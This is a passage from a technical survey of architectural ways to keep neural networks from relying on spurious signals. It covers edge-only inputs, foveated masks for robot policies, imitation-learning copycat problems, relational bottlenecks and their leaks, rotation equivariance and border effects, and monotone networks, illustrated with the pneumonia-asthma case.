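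The lens does not meet the conditions of the data-processing argument. It receives the spurious signal and may pass some of it on, and the classifier also receives an unedited copy of each image during training. The researchers added this copy because, without it, the classifier stopped using the shortcut, the lens then stopped removing the shortcut, and the classifier started using it again. Setting ρ is also difficult. The best value for the position dot was about 2.5%, roughly the area of the dot, and the researchers found it by checking accuracy on pictures without dots. They had no such clean set for their chest X-rays, and could show only that the classifier's attention moved from text in the corners towards the lungs.

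### Passing on only the edges

When the spurious signal is colour, a fixed filter can remove it from the whole image. The Sobel filter computes the horizontal and vertical differences in brightness, G_x and G_y, around each pixel and outputs the edge strength √(G_x² + G_y²). The weights in each difference add to zero, so adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the output unchanged.

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2022), in *InBiaseD*, tested this on photographs of ten kinds of object. The training photographs had a different tint for each class, and the test photographs had no tint. An ordinary network got 14.67% right, little better than guessing, while a network that received only edges got 77.75%. The same edge-only design trained on untinted photographs got 77.76%, so the tint made almost no difference, as expected from the inequality.

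The edge-only network was less accurate wherever colour and texture carry useful information. Accuracy fell from 81.02% to 77.76% on untinted photographs of the same objects, by 10 points on CIFAR-10, and by 13 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has many more classes. When trained to classify faces as male or female using only blond women and non-blond men, the edge-only network scored 55.90% overall, below the ordinary network's 66.10%. There, the loss of intended signal from discarding colour seems to have outweighed the benefit.

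Gowda and colleagues' own method uses edges to guide training instead. One network receives the full picture and a second receives the edges, and an additional loss encourages their internal features and predictions to match. Only the first network is used after training. It got 57.34% on the tinted task, far better than the ordinary network but 20 points below the edge-only one. On untinted photographs, it was the most accurate of the three, at 84.68%. Since it still received the tint, it could still learn to use it.

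### Foveated masks for robot policies

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mask network for robots inspired by the fovea, the small central region of the human retina that sees in fine detail. The network takes a camera image and a written instruction and gives each pixel a relevance between 0 and 1, with high values for the robot's gripper and the objects in the task. It learned to do this from human-annotated masks.

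Despite the name, the policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) always receives the full image. Researchers use the masks only while fine-tuning the policy on demonstrations of a task, and they switch off the mask network at run time. An added loss scales the mask and the policy's attention over the image so that each sums to 1, then penalises the squared difference between them. If a step that improves attention would worsen the predicted actions, the method removes the conflicting part of that step. This happened 11,152 times in 20,000 steps of one training run.

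The main tests used π0.5, a pretrained model that turns images and instructions into actions. On eight simulated tasks with three to five irrelevant objects on the table, its average success rate rose from 41% to 71%. On a real arm, across five tasks, the average rose from 27% to 53% with distractors and from 60% to 69% without them. Each real-arm task was attempted only 30 times per success rate, so the smaller gains, such as the rise from 47% to 57% in cloth folding with distractors, could be due to chance. But success rates also rose in simulation for all four models tested.

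This is a soft constraint, imposed through the loss. It may also share the weakness of late masking, because a patch on the mug can already contain information about the rest of the table by the time the policy attends to it. Distractors still lowered π0.5's success rate in simulation from 88% to 71%.

### Copied actions and the withholding of the past

Imitation learning trains a policy to predict what an expert did in recorded situations. If the input includes the past, the expert's previous action becomes a very available spurious signal. Suppose a driving record has ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds. The brake then stays as it was in 98% of frames, so a policy that repeats the previous action is 98% accurate on both training and held-out recordings. If that policy takes control at a red light with the brake on, it keeps braking and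 the car never pulls away. A policy that receives only the current picture might match the driver in just 95% of frames and still set off when the light turns green.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard in view can learn to brake when the light is on, while one trained with the dashboard masked has to use the road. In their experiments, adding the previous action to the input made policies worse at a simple control task and at Atari games, even though it helped them predict the expert's actions. To fix this, they trained one policy under many different masks over the factors of the input, then chose among the masks by consulting the expert or by letting the policy act, which breaks the correlation in the recordings.

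Leaving the previous action out of the input may not be enough, because it can still be inferred from two successive frames, which show whether the car is slowing down. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) therefore trains the policy's internal features adversarially against a second network trained to predict the previous action from them. Using a single frame would prevent this inference more reliably, but it would also hide how fast other cars are moving, which a driver needs to know.

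Whether a policy can keep a long history seems to depend on its type. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) studied policies that generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise, and found that they relied too little, rather than too much, on the link between past and future actions. Training them to predict past actions as well as future ones improved their performance with long histories. For such policies, removing the history would take away information that they already underuse.

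### Signals spread over every pixel

All these cuts fail when the spurious signal occupies the same pixels as the intended one. The lens, the exposure and the file compression, for example, leave faint traces throughout a picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined why vision encoders, the networks that turn images into embeddings, pick up these traces. They found that the traces correlate with content in standard training sets. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

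The researchers tested whether such correlations cause the sensitivity by recompressing the ImageNet training photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and varying how often a picture received the combination assigned to its class. As the correlation grew, the trained networks encoded the settings more strongly and lost more accuracy in recognizing objects when the settings changed. They also became better at detecting other traces, including resizing and the make of the camera, which the experiment had not tied to the labels. The early layers of every network encoded the compression settings. The later layers partly discarded this information in a network trained on the original photographs, but kept it in networks trained with a strong correlation.

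Masking the background would not help, since a bird cut out of a compressed photograph still contains compression artifacts. Blurring removes fine detail from the whole picture, and adding blurred pictures to the training data noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing such as compression, but had little effect on sensitivity to traces of the camera. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both by a large factor. The same combination raised accuracy on sketches of the ImageNet classes from 26.4% to 30.0%. It varies the traces during training, which weakens their link to the label but does not remove them from the pictures that the network later receives.

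## Passing on only the relations between objects

If the label depends only on how objects compare with one another, designers can leave the input whole and remove information deeper in the network. The network encodes each object in full, compares the encodings and passes on only the results. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call this a relational bottleneck in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*.

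### When comparisons are enough

Their definition starts from the task. Let X = (x_1, …, x_N) be the objects in an input and Y the label. A relation function r takes two objects and returns one or more numbers that describe how they relate. The relational signal R is the set of results for all pairs:

R = {r(x_i, x_j)} for i ≠ j

A task is relational if, for some r, this set contains everything that the objects reveal about the label:

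I(R; Y) = I(X; Y)

A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from the perceptual part of a network to the part that works out the answer.

In their main example, the network has to recognise the pattern in a row of three pictures. Dog-cat-dog and plane-car-plane both have the pattern ABA, while dog-cat-cat has the pattern ABB. Suppose an encoder produces these embeddings:

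dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1), plane (0.6, 0.8), car (0.8, −0.6)

Let r be the inner product, which multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds the results. Each embedding gives 1 with itself, and both dog with cat and plane with car give 0. The products for all pairs of positions form a relation matrix, and dog-cat-dog and plane-car-plane have the same one, with rows

(1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1)

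The matrix for dog-cat-cat is different, with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

Suppose that every ABA row in the training data shows animals and every ABB row shows vehicles. An ordinary network could learn to tell animals from vehicles and ignore the pattern. A network that receives only the relation matrix cannot take this shortcut, because a given pattern produces the same matrix for animals as for vehicles, and later layers cannot recover information that the matrix lacks (the data-processing inequality).

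### What each architecture compares and withholds

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built a bottleneck from a memory with two columns. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) reads a problem one picture at a time. An encoder turns picture t into an embedding z_t. A separate recurrent network, the controller, keeps a running state from step to step and gives the final answer, but it never receives z_t. At each step, the network stores z_t in one column and a tag k_t, produced by the controller, in the other. It also looks up the earlier entries:

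1. It takes the inner product of z_t with every stored embedding.
2. A softmax turns these products into weights w_i that sum to 1, and an S-shaped function turns each product into a confidence c_i between 0 and 1.
3. At the next step, the controller receives the weighted average of the old tags and confidences, multiplied by a learned gate g: g Σ_i w_i (k_i, c_i).

In dog-cat-dog, the third picture matches the first, so the controller gets back the tag it wrote at step 1. The same happens in plane-car-plane. The confidence value matters when the memory holds only one entry, because a softmax over a single number always gives 1. Without the confidence value, the ESBN got only 50% right when judging whether two pictures were the same.

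The Neural Turing Machine, an earlier memory network, has a controller that receives every embedding directly and writes to a single memory. According to *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), both networks read their memories by the same kind of matching, so the split memory is the likely reason the ESBN generalises better.

CoRelNet, short for Compositional Relational Network, does without the memory. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, designed it to find the minimum structure needed. It compares every embedding with every other, applies a softmax to each row of products, and passes the resulting matrix to a small fully connected network, the decoder:

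R_i = softmax(z_i·z_1, …, z_i·z_T)

The decoder never receives the embeddings. The older Relation Network also processes every pair, but it computes f(Σ g(z_i, z_j)), where f and g are fully connected networks and the sum runs over all pairs. Because g receives both full embeddings, it can encode that one of the objects is a dog as easily as it can encode that the two match.

The Abstractor, introduced by Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, adapts the attention mechanism of a transformer. In standard attention, object i receives a weighted average of the other objects' features:

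Σ_j softmax_j(⟨φ_q(x_i), φ_k(x_j)⟩) φ_v(x_j)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, φ_q and φ_k encode the two objects for comparison, and φ_v encodes the content to pass on. The Abstractor keeps the comparison but replaces φ_v(x_j) with a symbol s_j, a learned vector that in the simplest version depends only on the position j. Object i then receives a record of which positions it matched, but not the features of the objects at those positions. The Abstractor can run several comparisons in parallel, each with its own encoders, so one can match colours while another matches shapes.

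### Rules applied to new objects

Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested the ESBN on identity rules. The network received a row of three characters in an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern, then two characters of a second row, and chose the missing character from four options. In the hardest version, the training problems used only 5 of 100 characters and the test problems used the other 95.

| Network | All 100 characters in training | 5 characters in training |
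|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Transformer | 98.3% | 67.1% |
| Neural Turing Machine | 98.2% | 64.9% |
| Relation Network | 41.5% | 41.4% |

The transformer and the Neural Turing Machine learned the rule when they trained on all the characters, but lost about a third of their accuracy on new ones. The Relation Network's low score has another cause, since it did equally poorly on familiar characters. With ten times as many training problems, it reached 89.2% in one setting and 99.7% in another. Judging whether two characters are the same gives a fairer comparison. The Relation Network got 99.9% right after training on five characters but 66.8% after training on two. The ESBN got 100% in both cases, even with only four training problems in the second.

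The ESBN also trained faster. On the three harder tasks, it reached nearly perfect training accuracy after 100 to 200 weight updates, while the other networks needed thousands or tens of thousands. The transformer in this experiment had a single layer and trained from scratch, so we can't infer from its result how today's large pretrained models would perform. Webb and colleagues note that large language models can match college students on various analogy problems, though they train on far more data than a person ever receives.

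All the networks in the table also used temporal context normalisation. For each entry of the embeddings, it subtracts the mean over the pictures in a problem and divides by the standard deviation. This step itself compares the pictures, because it replaces each value with its position relative to the others. Without it, the ESBN failed to learn the same-or-different task at all. On identity rules with five training characters, the ESBN still got 95.2% without it, while the transformer fell to 38.6%. The split memory therefore helps even without the normalisation.

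CoRelNet's advantage over a transformer depended on the task. Kerg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of one family of shapes and tested them on another. CoRelNet got 97.7% right when deciding whether two rows followed the same pattern, while the transformer got 50.3%, which is about chance. The transformer did slightly better at deciding whether two objects were the same, with 96.3% against CoRelNet's 94.7%.

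Altabaa and colleagues tested the Abstractor on a sorting task with 48 artificial objects. Each object had one of 4 ranks on a main attribute and one of 12 on a second attribute that broke ties. The network received ten objects in random order and had to output their positions in sorted order. The Abstractor needed far fewer training examples than either a standard transformer of similar size or a copy of itself with standard attention at the point where it normally blocks the features. The copy is the better control because nothing else in the network changed. The same 48 objects appeared in training and testing, so the experiment tested how quickly the network learned the order, not how it handles new objects.

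### Spurious relations also pass through

A relational bottleneck withholds the attributes of objects, but the spurious signal may be a relation too. Kerg and colleagues tested this case by giving each object a background colour in a task that depended only on the relations between shapes.

The difficulty shows up in a small calculation. Suppose one part of an embedding encodes shape, another encodes colour, and a match on either adds 1 to the inner product. Then:

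same shape, different backgrounds: 1 + 0 = 1

different shapes, same background: 0 + 1 = 1

The decoder receives the same number in both cases, and that number does not show which property matched. The encoder therefore has to remove colour before the comparison, even for shapes that were not in the training data. In the experiment, versions of the ESBN and CoRelNet with random, untrained encoders did poorly. Trained encoders often did well only with a strong L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded entries of the embedding towards zero. The paper calls the colours spurious, but it describes them as distractors and does not link them to the answer in training. Colours that did predict the answer would probably be harder to remove, because training would reward the encoder for keeping them.

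The bottleneck worked much better when colour had its own place in the matrix. In another experiment, the pictures showed a shape, a colour, a shape and a colour, in that order. CoRelNet stayed close to perfect even with 98 of 100 shapes withheld from training, while the ESBN and the transformer declined. The entry comparing the two shapes is always in the same position, so the decoder can learn to use it and ignore the rest.

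### Do inner products guarantee a purely relational signal?

Webb and colleagues argue that the inner product in the ESBN and CoRelNet "guarantees that downstream processing is based only on relations". They also point out that inner products with separate encoders can approximate any relation function, which *Approximation of relation functions and attention mechanisms* (2024) proves. This undermines the guarantee when the encoders are separate, because a function of two objects can depend on just one of them.

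To see how, let φ encode x and ψ encode y, and suppose that training makes ψ(y) equal to the same vector c for every object. The relation becomes

⟨φ(x), ψ(y)⟩ = ⟨φ(x), c⟩

which depends on x alone. If the first entry of φ(x) is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and c = (1, 0), the "relation" is simply a detector for animals. The Abstractor normally has separate encoders, and a theorem by Altabaa and colleagues confirms that a single layer of it, without the softmax, can approximate any continuous r(x, y). This includes functions that ignore y. The softmax closes only half of this leak. If φ_k is constant, all the scores in a row are equal and the weights reveal nothing. If φ_q is constant, the weights still show which positions hold the objects with the highest values of some attribute.

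Separate encoders exist for a good reason. An order such as "greater than" changes its answer when the objects swap places, whereas an inner product with one shared encoder does not. Altabaa and colleagues tested this by giving 64 random objects a fixed order and training networks on half of the 4,096 possible pairs. The standard CoRelNet could not learn the order at all, while the Abstractor and a CoRelNet with separate encoders learned it. One way to represent the order is

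φ(x) = (rank of x, 1), ψ(y) = (1, −rank of y)

whose inner product is the rank of x minus the rank of y. Changing the last entry of ψ(y) to zero leaves the rank of x alone. The flexibility that lets a network express an order also lets it pass on a single object's attribute.

A shared encoder closes this leak but leaves another. Suppose it turns each of three objects into a single number, a, b or c, none of them zero. The later layers receive only the products ab, ac and bc, yet they can recover each value:

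a² = (ab)(ac) / (bc)

If the three values are 2, 3 and 5, their pairwise products are 6, 10 and 15, and the first value, a, satisfies a² = 6 × 10 / 15 = 4. The products therefore determine the three values, except that all three signs could be flipped. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, the values cannot be negative, so the products determine them completely. The spurious signal gets through if the encoder gives animals larger numbers than vehicles.

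With longer embeddings, the products no longer determine every entry, but the length of an embedding can still carry an attribute. CoRelNet makes this easy because its matrix includes each object's product with itself, which is the square of the embedding's length. The formal definition excludes these products. The softmax does not hide them, because it removes only a constant added to every entry in a row. For example, if the embeddings are two unequal numbers a and b, the differences between entries in the same row are still a(a − b) and b(b − a), which again determine both numbers up to a common sign.

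One of CoRelNet's results may depend on this leak. In a task called "left-of", two objects of different brightness appear in a grid, and the network has to determine whether the darker one is on the left. The answer changes if the objects swap places, so a symmetric comparison between them should not be enough. CoRelNet still got 99.2% right, likely because the lengths of the embeddings revealed each object's brightness.

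### Which versions close the leaks

Combining a shared encoder with embeddings of norm 1 removes both leaks. A one-dimensional embedding can then only be 1 or −1, and the inner product of every object's embedding with itself is 1.

Temporal context normalisation achieves something similar by another route. Consider these unnormalised embeddings:

dog (3, 1), cat (1, 2), plane (2, 2), car (4, 3)

The dog's product with itself is 10 and the plane's is 8. The plane's product with the car is 14, higher than its product with itself, although Kerg and colleagues state that an inner product always scores identical objects higher than different ones. That is true only if the embeddings have equal lengths. After normalisation over the three pictures in a row, and before any learned rescaling, both dog-cat-dog and plane-car-plane give a matrix with rows

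(1, −2, 1), (−2, 4, −2), (1, −2, 1)

The normalisation removes any value that all the pictures in a problem share, such as a feature that marks them all as animals. It keeps the differences between those pictures, so it would not hide the brightness in the "left-of" task.

A network can also compare objects by distance. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, passed two inputs through the same encoder and based the response on the distance between their embeddings. An object's distance from itself is always zero, and adding the same vector to both embeddings does not change the distance, so the distance does not reveal either object's absolute value. *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction* (2023) also uses the same projection weights for both objects, but it takes an inner product without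 fixing the lengths of the projected vectors. The product therefore depends on those lengths as well, so the paper's claim that it represents only relations is too strong.

Even with a shared encoder and unit-length vectors, the matrix can still show which kind of object is present. Training could place all animals close together and all vehicles far apart, so that dog and cat have a product of 0.9 while plane and car have a product of 0. The formal definition allows this, because "both are animals" is a relation between two objects.

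Freezing the encoder at random weights would stop training from arranging the embeddings this way. The ESBN still scored 100% on identity rules with an untrained encoder and five training characters. But an untrained encoder also cannot learn to ignore a background colour, so this version did poorly in the test with coloured backgrounds.

It is unclear how often trained networks use these leaks. Kerg and colleagues found that the ESBN and CoRelNet generalised worse with separate encoders than with a shared one. Leaks could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that separate encoders have to learn to give pairs of identical objects high scores, while a shared encoder tends to do so from the start.

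### Tasks that also need the objects themselves

A narrower bottleneck suits fewer tasks. CoRelNet passes on only one number per pair of objects, which makes it hard to represent two kinds of match at once. When the task was to say whether two objects shared a colour, a shape, both or neither, it got 47.2% right and a transformer got 89.1%. The Abstractor addresses this limit by making several comparisons in parallel. Altabaa and colleagues found that it clearly outperformed CoRelNet on the card game SET, where three cards form a set if each of four attributes is either the same on all three or different on all three.

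Many tasks also require the features that a bottleneck withholds. For example, relations are enough to name the pattern in dog-cat-dog, but not the animal that appears twice. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) warns more generally that constraints unsuited to a task can lower performance. Campbell and Cohen observed a similar trade-off inside the encoder. They trained a relational network on four-sided figures and compared its image embeddings with those from a standard method. A simple model predicted a figure's regularity better from the relational network's embeddings, explaining 89% of the variation compared with 68%. But the kind of figure was harder to identify from them, with 86% accuracy compared with 92%. The two networks also differed in their encoders and training objectives, so the bottleneck may not account for the whole difference.

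Hybrid designs restore the missing features through a second path. For mathematics problems such as expanding polynomials, Altabaa and colleagues let the final part of the network attend to both an ordinary encoder and an Abstractor. This hybrid was more accurate than a standard transformer on all five kinds of problem, even when the transformer was enlarged to about the same number of weights. The best version selected its symbols partly by the objects' features, which the researchers acknowledge weakens the bottleneck.

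The Dual Attention Transformer, from Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, combines both paths in every layer. Some attention heads, the units that run attention in parallel, pass on features as usual. Others pass on the results of comparisons together with symbols that identify the objects:

Σ_j α_ij (r(x_i, x_j) W_r + s_j W_s)

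where α_ij is the attention weight and W_r and W_s are learned weights. Altabaa and Lafferty report that this design learned from less data and needed fewer weights on tasks that included language modelling and image processing.

A hybrid is only a soft constraint, because a spurious attribute can still pass through the ordinary path. Kerg and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they gave the decoders of the ESBN and CoRelNet the embeddings as well as the comparisons. Accuracy on new objects fell, even though the decoders still received all the information they needed.

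Training itself can nearly close the path that carries each object's own features. *RelateAnything* (2026) describes a model that names the relation between two objects in a picture. An optional path lets each object's features influence the answer directly, through a learned gate that starts at 0.1. Training reduced the gate to between 0.014 and 0.044, and removing the path lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1%. However, the paper also finds that giving a model the objects' names raises its benchmark score without helping it on other data. For example, "riding" is a good guess for a person and a horse even without looking at the picture.

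## Building in symmetries and monotone responses

A relational bottleneck limits what the later layers of a network receive. Designers can instead pass on the whole input and restrict how the output responds when the input changes. A symmetry constraint keeps the output the same when, for example, an image is rotated or shifted. A monotone constraint stops the output from falling when a chosen input rises. Both help when designers know something about how the right answer should respond to changes in the input but cannot cleanly remove the spurious signal from it.

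### Invariance, equivariance and averaging

Let g be a transformation such as a quarter turn, and write gx for the transformed input. A function f is invariant to g if, for every input x,

f(gx) = f(x)

and equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x)

where g′ is a fixed transformation of the output that matches g. A network that decides whether a tissue sample contains a tumour should be invariant to rotation, because samples lie on the slide at arbitrary angles. A network that outlines the tumour should be equivariant, because the outline has to turn with the picture.

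The transformations in such a constraint form a group: any two in a row amount to another member of the group, and each has an inverse. The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are a group of four. Averaging over a group turns any function into an invariant one. If r is a quarter turn, the average is

f̄(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)]

Suppose a network gives a picture the scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in its four orientations. The average is 0.4. If the picture starts in a different one of these orientations, the network gives the same four scores in a different order, so the average is still 0.4.

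Weight sharing achieves this inside the network. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, studied group equivariant convolutions, which apply each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, using the same weights. This produces four feature maps. Rotating the picture by a quarter turn rotates and reorders the maps but doesn't change their values, so the maximum over all positions and all four maps is invariant.

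Suppose a laboratory always laid tumour samples with the cut edge at the top and healthy samples with the cut edge at the side. An ordinary network could learn to classify samples by the position of the edge. A rotation-invariant network gives the same answer wherever the edge is, so it cannot use the edge's position, however predictive that signal is. It can still use the angle between the tissue and anything that does not turn with it, such as a printed label. A network invariant only to quarter turns can also distinguish smaller tilts, because no quarter turn changes a tilt of 10 degrees into one of 30. Digitally rotating a picture by such an angle also creates artefacts in its corners, which Edixhoven and colleagues removed by blanking out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

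### What a correct symmetry gains

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, split any function f into its group average f̄ and a remainder f⊥ that averages to zero. If the right answer is invariant and every orientation is equally likely, replacing f with f̄ lowers the mean squared error by exactly the mean of (f⊥)². For the scores above, the remainders are 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 0, so the error falls by 0.095, whatever the right answer is.

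This result does not depend on how f was trained, so it also applies to a network that learned the cut-edge shortcut. On a shifted test set where all orientations are equally common, averaging removes the part of the error that comes from orientation. But averaging cannot add information about tumours that the network never learned. If the network learned only the orientation, its averaged output is the same for every picture. Building in the symmetry before training avoids this, because the network then has to learn another signal.

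For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the expected gain. With d inputs, n training examples (more than d + 1) and noise of variance σ², it is

σ² × dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of free weights that the symmetry removes. A picture of 8 by 8 pixels has 64 inputs. The four rotations tie its pixels together in sets of four, which leaves 16 free weights and removes 48. With 200 examples, the gain is 48/135, or about 0.36σ². Ordinary least squares has an expected error of about 0.47σ² on top of the noise, so the symmetry removes three quarters of it. With 2,000 examples the gain is only about 0.02σ². The size of the gain also depends on the group. With 200 examples, invariance to a reflection that flips the sign of one input gains 0.007σ², while invariance to every reordering of the inputs gains 0.47σ².

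The regression formula assumes inputs with no preferred direction, so the training data contain no orientation shortcut. The formula describes a reduction in the number of examples the model needs, which is separate from protection against a spurious signal.

### When the symmetry is wrong

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses digits to show three ways a built-in symmetry can relate to a task. Invariance to half turns is correct for 0, which keeps its label, and incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for 4, meaning that a turned 4 does not occur in the data.

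A rotation-invariant classifier gives the same label to all rotated versions of a picture, so at best it chooses their most common label and gets the versions with other labels wrong. Suppose 6s make up 12% of the digits and 9s 8%, and each 9 is an upside-down 6. A classifier invariant to half turns then gets at least 8% of the digits wrong, regardless of its size or the amount of training data.

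The extrinsic case is less clear. Earlier work found that building in the symmetry could help, but Wang and colleagues prove that it can also do harm. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) uses two digits to show what an invariant network might lose. The digits look very similar when aligned but are easy to tell apart in their natural orientations.

Wang and colleagues assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Under this assumption, the laboratory's tumour samples would be an extrinsic case, and losing the cut-edge shortcut would count as harm. The designers have to decide whether orientation is part of the intended signal, because they cannot determine this from the training data alone.

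### Position information from the image border

An ordinary convolution is equivariant to translation, so taking the maximum over all positions should discard an object's location, but Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that this argument fails at the image border. Geirhos and colleagues presumably relied on the argument when they wrote that a convolutional network could not learn their star-and-moon location shortcut.

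A row of five pixels shows why. Suppose a filter copies each pixel one place to the left. If the only bright pixel is at the right end, its copy lands on the fourth position, and the maximum of the output is 1. If the bright pixel is at the left end, its copy falls outside the row and a standard layer discards it, so the maximum is 0. The maximum therefore depends on which end the pixel was at, even though the filter has the same weights everywhere.

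Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks use this information as a shortcut. Their pictures showed a red and a green block, and the task was to say which was on the left. In training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. A second test set swapped these heights. The table gives the accuracy of a four-layer convolutional network with different treatments of the border.

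| Border treatment | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zeros, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Opposite edges joined | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros around the picture to apply every filter weight to every pixel, so the output keeps the copy that a standard layer would discard. This removed the shortcut but lowered the score on the ordinary test by about 10 points. Joining opposite edges also removed the shortcut, but it put blocks from opposite sides of the picture next to each other, which makes left and right harder to judge.

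The effect extends to objects far from the border, because the receptive field grows with depth. A ResNet-18 trained to report an object's location succeeded even when the object was 128 pixels from the border. Every pixel in a standard 224-pixel photograph is within 112 pixels of a border.

Networks also encode position without being trained to report it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained to classify photographs and trained one small extra layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from the networks' features. The correlation between predicted and true position was 0.742 for VGG-16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.012 when the extra layer received the picture instead of the features. The correlations were higher on a plain white image, so the information did not come from the picture's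 content.

When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG-16, the correlation fell to 0.381. But in the red-and-green test, the network without padding relied on position most, so leaving out padding does not always reduce reliance on position. The results probably differ because Islam and colleagues kept weights that had been learned with padding, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert trained each version from the start. Their network could therefore learn to use whatever border effects remained.

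Some tasks need position. In the experiments of Islam and colleagues, a network that labels every pixel scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without it on a standard measure of overlap. Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use location when it truly distinguishes the classes, and they consider using it a problem mainly when data are scarce. Full convolution raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per ImageNet class, but made little difference with the full training set.

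### How one layer can break the symmetry

If two layers are both equivariant, so is their combination:

f₂(f₁(gx)) = f₂(g′f₁(x)) = g″f₂(f₁(x))

If one layer breaks this chain, the whole network loses the guarantee. The usual cause is subsampling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only some positions or one value per window. For example, taking the maximum over windows of two in a row of five pixels covers pixels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and leaves out pixel 5. If the row is reversed, the windows leave out the original pixel 1 instead.

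For square inputs, Edixhoven and colleagues prove that a layer keeps its symmetry under quarter turns only if

(i − k) mod s = 0

where i is the width of the layer's input, k the width of its window and s the step between windows. With a window of 3 and a step of 2, an input 33 pixels wide meets the condition and one 32 pixels wide does not. The researchers trained a supposedly invariant network to tell a picture from the same picture turned by 90 degrees. It succeeded perfectly at 32 pixels and could not do it at 33.

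Training can widen this gap even when the task does not require it. Edixhoven and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with built-in quarter-turn symmetry to classify ImageNet photographs, which are mostly upright. The mismatch between the features of a turned picture and the turned features of the original grew in the last stage and ended up larger than in the untrained network. It also grew in a network trained on tissue samples, where orientation should carry no information. Networks with this mismatch generalised worse to unseen rotations than exactly symmetric ones but matched or beat them on common benchmarks, so benchmark accuracy does not show whether the symmetry constraint holds.

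Designers can restore exact symmetry by choosing input sizes that meet the condition at every layer, or by using the subsampling layers designed to preserve it in *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2021). According to *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023), convolutions whose edges wrap around and activation functions applied to each value separately preserve the symmetry, but max-pooling and convolutions that skip positions do not. Rotations by other angles are harder because the rotated image no longer lines up with the pixel grid. *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors* (2026) derives an error for each layer that depends on the grid spacing.

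### The pneumonia case

Sometimes designers know only the direction in which an input should move the output. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

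Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and could not tell what similar rules the networks might contain. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a different model to the same data, which covered 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each. This model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It learned the same asthma pattern, but doctors could see the term and set it to zero or redraw it. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too received earlier or more intensive care.

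Whether the asthma signal is spurious depends on how the model is used. In his lecture slides, Caruana (2022) says the original model is correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

### Forcing an output never to fall

The simplest monotone network restricts the signs of its weights, an approach that *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces to Archer and Wang in 1993. In a network with one hidden layer, the effect of input x_j on the output is

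∂f/∂x_j = Σ_i v_i φ′(h_i) w_ij

where w_ij is the weight from the input to hidden unit i, v_i the weight from that unit to the output, h_i the unit's weighted sum and φ′ the slope of its activation function. If the weights are never negative and the activation function never falls, no term in the sum is negative. The first-layer weights of other inputs can have either sign.

Restricting the signs also limits the shapes the network can learn. ReLU bends only upwards, and so does any sum of ReLU units with non-negative weights. The network can therefore represent a risk that rises ever faster, but not one that levels off. In the pneumonia model, the risk score for age is about 0 at 70 and 0.35 at 86, and it levels off above 90. A curve that passes through the first two points and never bends downwards must reach at least 0.66 by age 100. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal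 Models* (2025) describes how Runje and Shankaranarayana fixed this by changing the activation functions so that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function.

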